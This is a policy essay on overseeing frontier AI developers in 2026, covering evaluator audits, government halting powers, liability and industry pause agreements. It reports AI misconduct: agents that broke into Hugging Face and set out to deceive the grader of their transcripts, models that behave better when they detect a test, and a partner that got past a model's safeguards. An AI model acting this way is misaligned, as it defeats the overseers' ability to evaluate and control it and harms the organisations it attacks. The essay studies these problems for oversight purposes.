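AEF-1, a less demanding standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives evaluators a checklist for showing that they had enough independence, access and transparency. It is voluntary and, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, covers access to systems, data and documents but not to source code or the people who wrote it. General management certificates are weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which tests whether a company has processes for managing AI, but both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems in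 2026.

Grades help readers judge how much to trust a clean report, but a company could also buy the cheapest grade of audit and advertise that it had passed. Setting the required grade according to what the company is doing would be more useful. For example, a developer that lets unreleased models run its research could need at least AAL-2.

### Asking staff to explain what AI has built

Evaluators who interview a company's staff rely on them to understand their own work, which is becoming a less safe assumption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development, meaning it did most of the task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

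Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test how well people understand their work instead of testing the code. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The team then attends a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice to learn the material from scratch. They have to explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

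The meeting resembles an oral defence of a thesis. No one has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer each important question well. The team must understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain the model's internal behaviour, because nobody in the field can do that reliably.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problems. If a department keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected systems. Staff can appeal, and a fail shouldn't count against them in performance reviews, because otherwise they would hide what they don't know.

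An auditor can check only a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one, and Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for three months. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random sampling is good at showing that a company has broadly lost track of its work, but it could easily miss a single project that nobody understands. To find that project, auditors would have to deliberately pick the riskiest ones.

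Nobody has yet shown that these audits make AI safer, and their biggest gap is the exemption for model internals. A team could describe every line of its training code correctly and still produce a misaligned model. But the audits could catch simpler failures like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they shared a software installation system that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. An auditor might have exposed the flaw by asking the team to explain how the isolation worked.

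These audits would slow development, which is part of their purpose, so they would work best if every frontier developer had to undergo them. Such a rule would also give regulators a clearer trigger for a pause than the percentage of code that AI writes, since nobody knows what percentage is too high.

### Too few people who can do the work

Good evaluators are scarce because they need the skills that AI developers pay the most for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

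Finding qualified evaluators may be harder than funding them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Placing teams of six at ten developers would take 60 people, plus a smaller group to repeat some of their work, and a government could easily afford that. But nearly all of them would have to know how frontier models are trained, and many people who know this have worked for a developer or hope to. Excluding people who recently worked for a developer or who own shares in one would make evaluators more independent but leave fewer candidates. Paid training posts, longer careers in public service and limits on moving straight to a developer would help, though slowly.

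Relying on one evaluator is also risky. If METR assesses several developers, its blind spots affect all of those assessments, and it becomes an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators with access to unreleased models will need security close to that of the developers.

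AI can do some of the evaluators' work, as it did at OpenAI, and they will have to use it when a single incident produces more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Evaluators should test an AI assistant before they trust it. They could plant known cases of deception in transcripts and count how many the assistant finds, or they could give the same material to two models from different developers and investigate where the models disagree.

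### Models that know it is a test

Even a well-staffed evaluator can get a misleading result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The newer models available in late 2026 are probably better at this.

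A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model sometimes behaved worse when the company suppressed internal signals that seemed to represent being tested. At least part of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on its detecting that it was being tested.

More realistic tests help, but each improvement may work only until the next model. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators logs of real work inside the company, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. However, logs show misbehaviour only after it has happened, and models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. An evaluator could also take a real task from the logs and rerun it with one detail changed, such as by adding an unlocked file that the agent has no permission to open.

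Knowing about a test can also make models behave worse, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. The agents knew they were being tested and even read the research paper that described the test. They believed a grader would read their transcripts, so they set out to deceive it. An evaluator who assumed that models always behave best when tested would not have predicted this.

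## Who can stop a developer: governments, courts and liability

An evaluator can report that a model is too dangerous to use, but only someone with legal power can make an unwilling developer stop. In December 2026 the United States still had no law written for that purpose. In June, however, its government used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw two models in a single evening. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to create a dedicated power to halt a model.

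### Four ways to halt a model

| Route | Who has to prove what | Speed | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model waits until the regulator decides | Any activity that needs the licence |
| Blocking order | An official shows that the model is too dangerous | Hours or days, once the official knows about it | Training and internal use, if the law includes them |
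| Injunction | A plaintiff shows a probable breach of the law and urgent harm | Days to months | Any activity that breaks a law |
| Damages | A victim shows fault, loss and a link between them | Usually years | Only harm to people outside the company |

American drug makers need a licence in this sense, because they can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A licence is the only one of the four that works before anyone has noticed a problem. But a slow regulator holds up safe products along with dangerous ones, and a licence to sell a model wouldn't cover a model that a company only uses internally.

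Where regulators rely on blocking orders, a developer can go ahead until an official finds a reason to intervene. The European Commission, for example, can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only in the European market. Officials can't block a model they don't know about, so blocking orders depend on the disclosure and evaluation described earlier.

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary injunction within a day, but the plaintiff needs evidence that the developer is probably breaking a law. California's attorney general, who is seeking an injunction against OpenAI, sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Few laws regulate how a company may train a model, so an injunction against training itself is hard to get.

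A claim for damages doesn't halt anything directly. It works only if a developer stops, or takes more care, because it expects to pay.

### How the government withdrew two models in an evening

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorise a mandatory licence.

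Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains how the department could issue such an order. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can require a licence for such exports by sending a company a letter, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

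The legal argument was plausible, but export law has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that. Users receive a model's answers over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. It would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, since otherwise it would not need to block all foreign access.

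Accounts differ on why the government acted against Anthropic's model Fable. According to David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the model's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a third explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision because it followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for danger.

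The models became available again on July 1, after 19 days. The episode showed that a government can halt a product quickly. It gives less reason to expect that governments can control internal use, which the letter restricted only by accident. Rozenshtein points out that shutting out foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Approval for GPT-5.6

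On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. It also shared the partners' names with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the best way to reach a wider release but didn't want such vetting to become permanent. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

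The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

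Several observers call the result licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does, because the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may release its model. Lee (2026) reached the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The R Street Institute, which usually favours free markets, agrees in *The Fable Fiasco*, describing the letter to Anthropic as the mandatory approval that the executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

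They are right about the release of the most powerful models. OpenAI held back a model that was ready to launch when the government asked, and released it when the government agreed. No law made it wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. However, an ordinary licence comes with a published standard, a decision that the applicant can appeal, and usually a deadline, and as far as outsiders can tell, this system has none of these. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the executive order for relying on broad discretion and avoiding the usual rulemaking and accountability.

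It is also a poor safeguard against losing control of AI. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so a model that deceives its developers but is mediocre at hacking might never be reviewed. The government also intervened at the point of release, which is too late for models that are dangerous inside the company. Three days after Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and most of them ran on an unreleased model.

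### The FRONTIER Act

The most important section of the main safety bill in Congress would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with four colleagues, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53.

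The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) connects this power to outside evaluators. Any frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

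The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

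These deadlines could leave the secretary only five days to issue the final order, if a developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide. If the secretary missed the deadline for the final order, the halt would end, and the secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. In the earlier example, a two-month head start was worth $200 million, or about $3.3 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about three times the gain. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by retraining the model slightly.

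The bill leaves a serious gap by defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The government could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. As Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, so the secretary could not issue an emergency order against them. Adding a second trigger based on test results, as suggested earlier for the state laws, would close the gap.

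Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes closest to a licence. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

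None of these had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached a full House vote.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Its threshold for blocking a model uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act's, $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths or serious injuries, though TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) makes it sound unusually lax. The big difference is that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model.

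*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how hard it could be to block a model in court under Anthropic's draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose the least demanding one. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

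Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates research. Free speech law also offers a respectable argument for involving a court early. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether model weights are speech but wants any licensing system to protect free speech anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. If judges treated weights like films, they might strike down a power to block weights without a prompt court ruling.

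A judge with no prior knowledge would need weeks to understand a dispute over an unreleased model, and the company would have most of the evidence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Amodei's five principles

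Six weeks later, Dario Amodei proposed a considerably stronger measure, a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The law would let the government block training as well as releases.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
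|---|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | Commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government |
| Who would check developers | Evaluators with a government licence | Evaluators who certify themselves | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
| State AI safety laws | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides them, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | States could go further in most areas |

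The most original element is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one. That would give people time to study the model first.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the newest model could work on its successor for only the last 30 days. If AI sped up research enough to produce a new model every 60 days, no model could help build its immediate successor. The wait therefore restricts self-improvement more as development accelerates, as it should.

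As an experiment, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before its newest model can work on a successor. In a 120-day development cycle, the model could still do that work for 106 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for a runaway process. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between 12 and 18 months, though the actual delay would be shorter because staff and older models could keep working. Häggström would rather stop development altogether, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

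A company could get around the wait by using a model before its training officially ended, or by deciding that a new model didn't advance the frontier. A law would have to define when training ends and what counts as advancing the frontier, and someone would have to check the company's logs to see which model was doing the research.

### What liability can do

People who sue a developer for negligence have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep this rule alongside regulation and says that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it complied with an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

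Liability has an advantage over the other checks because no official has to understand the model in advance. The developer knows the most about the risk, and the prospect of paying large damages gives it a reason to act on what it knows. This should work reasonably well for moderate harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's records and costing the hospital $5 million. Reasonable care is harder to define for an advanced model, since nobody has a reliable method of aligning one. Courts often consider what other companies do, so if every developer skips the same precaution, skipping it may look reasonable.

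Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $500 million. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the public $5 billion on average but the developer only $250 million, so the developer won't pay more than that for it.

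A negligence rule can give a developer somewhat more reason to buy safeguards than strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose the safeguard costs $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer won't buy it, because it reduces the expected bill by only $250 million. Under negligence, buying it removes the whole $500 million bill if a court would consider the safeguard part of reasonable care. Neither rule would persuade the developer to spend $2 billion on the safeguard, although the public would gain far more than that.

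A company's market value also overstates what it could pay. Much of that value reflects expected future profits, and shareholders would lose confidence in those profits on the day of a catastrophe.

### What insurance can add

Governments could require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay something for the risk in advance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But an insurer that covers the first $10 billion of a trillion-dollar loss has no financial interest in the other $990 billion. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a single flawed model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

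Nuclear liability law offers a partial model for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The total available is about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give OpenAI a financial reason to care whether Anthropic's monitors work. But the law caps what the owners pay and leaves Congress to deal with anything above the cap, so owners don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

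Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for dangerous conduct before a catastrophe could leave no company to sue. American courts would first have to change how they award punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Under that limit, a victim who lost $2 million could expect less than $20 million in punitive damages, which is small compared with a head start worth $200 million.

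If a misaligned system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could sue. Liability may still make such an outcome less likely, because the precautions developers take to avoid lawsuits over smaller harms, such as a stolen database, may also help prevent a catastrophe. But someone must also be able to stop a developer before it causes a harm that would leave no working court.

The FRONTIER Act would shield evaluators from most liability. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This is understandable, since one claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit and few would take the work without protection. But it also means that a careless evaluator could lose its licence without having to pay damages.

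### Whether the rules favour large companies

David Sacks dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argues big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but businesses making many small, specialised models can't. The concern is legitimate, because if audits and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

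The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by exempting small developers. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Reaching 10^26 operations would take an Nvidia H100 chip about 70 million hours running at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, far beyond the budget of an ordinary business that wants a custom chatbot. Sacks may have a point about businesses that adapt someone else's giant model, because the bill counts the original training along with later changes. It is unclear whether such a business becomes a frontier developer under the bill, and lawmakers should settle that.

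Exempting every small model would carry its own risks. Safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Some of Amodei's proposals would also help smaller competitors. For example, the 60- to 90-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders and give the companies behind them time to catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also accuses Amodei of favouring rules that benefit Anthropic, but wants the government to take more control. Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Anthropic's leaked draft supports Karpf's suspicion, since it would have let evaluators certify themselves and made the company hard to stop. Having no rules would suit the largest developers at least as well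 as rules written in their favour, so the best answer to regulatory capture is for legislators to write the rules with advice from people whom the developers don't pay.

### Whether the government would abuse the power

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best reason to worry about giving officials the power to shut off AI models. Anthropic's contract barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when the Commerce Department cut off Fable and Mythos in June.

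Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for safety, because a developer that can't change a model after delivery can't fix it if it misbehaves. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

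The June order may have been justified on its facts, as the Center for American Progress concedes, but nobody outside could check. The government had also punished the company for its contract terms before deciding whether the company's products were safe. The Center describes hypothetical cases in which officials secretly demand political changes to a model in exchange for approval, or give one party early access to the best AI before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened.

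A statute with clear limits would make such abuse harder. The FRONTIER Act would require evidence, reasons, expiry dates and notice to Congress. It would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act. An administration could try to avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as a security threat too small to count as a catastrophe.

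The bill's protection is weakest in the first 45 days. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer that believed the secretary was punishing it for its speech would apparently have to wait for the final order. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the developer might never get a hearing in court. Anthropic lost its two models for 19 days in June, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long.

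Anthropic's draft would prevent this by making the government go to court first, but that would leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. A company wrongly halted for a few weeks would lose money and customers, but the harm from failing to halt a dangerous model could be irreversible. It would be safer to let the secretary act immediately and have a judge hear the company's challenge, including any claim of retaliation, within a week.

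### A government that keeps the secret

Officials could also misuse their power by refusing to act. In the essay for the AI Futures Project described earlier, Kokotajlo predicts that a company with a secret AGI would tell the White House, even if the company's leaders were acting against the public interest. If they hid the project from the president and an employee exposed it, the president might shut it down. If they had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, the president would see the employee as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the warning. Kokotajlo adds that the president lacks the expertise to judge a safety case.

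Kokotajlo's scenario is a forecast, and the Trump administration's relations with Anthropic in 2026 did not resemble a conspiracy. But the administration has kept its testing framework secret and approved a model without publishing its reasons. The scenario requires little more than this kind of secrecy and a president who wants the project to succeed.

The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to it because only the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order, and the president can dismiss the secretary. Its section on emergency orders requires the secretary to tell Congress about each order within three days, but not about an evaluator's warning that led to no order. A simple improvement would be to send every such warning to the secretary and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time.

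Leaving oversight to the companies could also concentrate power. According to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, if AI greatly accelerates research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. The police and the army might then depend on a single company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The essay recommends that a third party verify what such a company is doing.

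State governments could provide a check that the White House doesn't control. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive evaluators' reports on the largest developers. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would leave their general laws in force, including nuisance laws like the one California is using against OpenAI. An attorney general who read an alarming report could still ask a judge for an injunction if the secretary did nothing. Anthropic's October draft would have taken away much of that power.

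## Agreements to slow down among companies and among states

A developer that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. By June 2026, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warned that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation it considers missing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, asks what a joint pause would require and whether it would be legal.

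If the leading developer is four months ahead and stops for six, it would restart two months behind. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, by the time the company resumed, its rivals' models would handle tasks almost three times as long as when the pause began (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). The company would have had six months to study its own model, but a rival that hadn't stopped would have the most capable model in the world.

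In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because researchers could have learned little about the danger from such weak models, just as they would learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks they can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

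For a joint agreement to work, each company must be confident that the others are slowing down. The agreement therefore needs a shared limit, a way to measure it, a way to verify that everyone is keeping to it, and a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic adds that the parties should agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides disputes.

A clear limit isn't enough by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

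The simplest penalty for cheating is that everyone else starts racing again. That would deter a company that gains a lot from its rivals' restraint, but not one that thinks it is a few months from winning. An agreement therefore also needs a penalty that still hurts a company in the lead.

### What the companies have proposed

| Proposal in 2026 | Shared limit | Measure | Verification | Cost of breaking it |
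|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps (September) | Limits on the rate of progress, for companies to agree | For companies to agree | Evaluators inside each company | None unless governments impose one |
| White House accord (September) | None on capability or pace | Each company's own controls | An outside auditor, reporting to the company's board | None in law |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Standards for testing and incident reports | Tests before release | Auditors certified by the new body | No powers announced |
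| OpenAI's evolving limits (November) | A limit that changes over time, with no number | Perplexity | Nobody named | Nobody named to impose one |

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen in that order. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they stop training models.

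It makes sense to start with verification, because a company can't rely on a promise that nobody checks. But METR's team at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic whether Google is keeping its promise. A similar team would have to work at every company and be free to tell the others whether that company was within the agreed limit. The evaluators could report only this, without revealing how a model works, which should be easier for companies to accept than publishing the evidence.

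The second step is much less developed. One company could take "enough time" to mean two weeks and another six months, so the companies would have to agree on a minimum before an evaluator could catch anyone breaking it. Amodei's legislative proposals in November included a waiting period in days, but as a government requirement.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Sam Altman also came to support slowing down. After the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. On September 23, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would go more slowly and asked for common standards within and between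 countries, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

In November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that would change as people learned more. An adjustable limit is reasonable, because a fixed one might be too loose to prevent a disaster or might stay in place long after researchers had solved the problem it was meant for. But OpenAI didn't specify a number or say who would enforce it. The companies closest to the limit will put pressure on whoever adjusts it, so the choice of that person or body matters as much as the first number.

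An agreement would be easier to enforce during training if it set its limit using perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours. Developers track how well a model predicts text throughout the first stage of training, so an evaluator could watch perplexity fall and stop the run when it reached the limit. Tests of hacking or research ability usually come later, when the company has already spent the money and has a strong reason to use the model. As described earlier, though, perplexity misses most of what reinforcement learning adds after that first stage.

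OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could fill the gap in OpenAI's proposal if governments gave it real powers. According to the same post, OpenAI believes AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The company is therefore asking for a way to slow development while it continues to build the systems that would make slowing down necessary. This is consistent if it expects its rivals to build them anyway.

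### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the only one of these documents that already has all the main American developers' names on it. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the accord is only about machines far beyond human ability.)

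The accord has four layers, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, they should "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, they should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Fourth, an "independent committee of the board of directors" should receive reports from the first three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

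The first layer is better than much of the law because it applies during training and has no threshold for deaths or damage. Under its plain wording, the attack on Hugging Face counts as a failure. The fourth layer would have given the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring a better chance of being heard. Their warning went to executives who wanted to meet a release date, whereas a board committee might have asked more questions.

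But the reports stay inside the company, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives them. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg said the committee would belong to each company's own board. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can choose its directors, so a committee there would have limited independence from him. The company also picks its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

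Breaking the accord carries no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" without naming any. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

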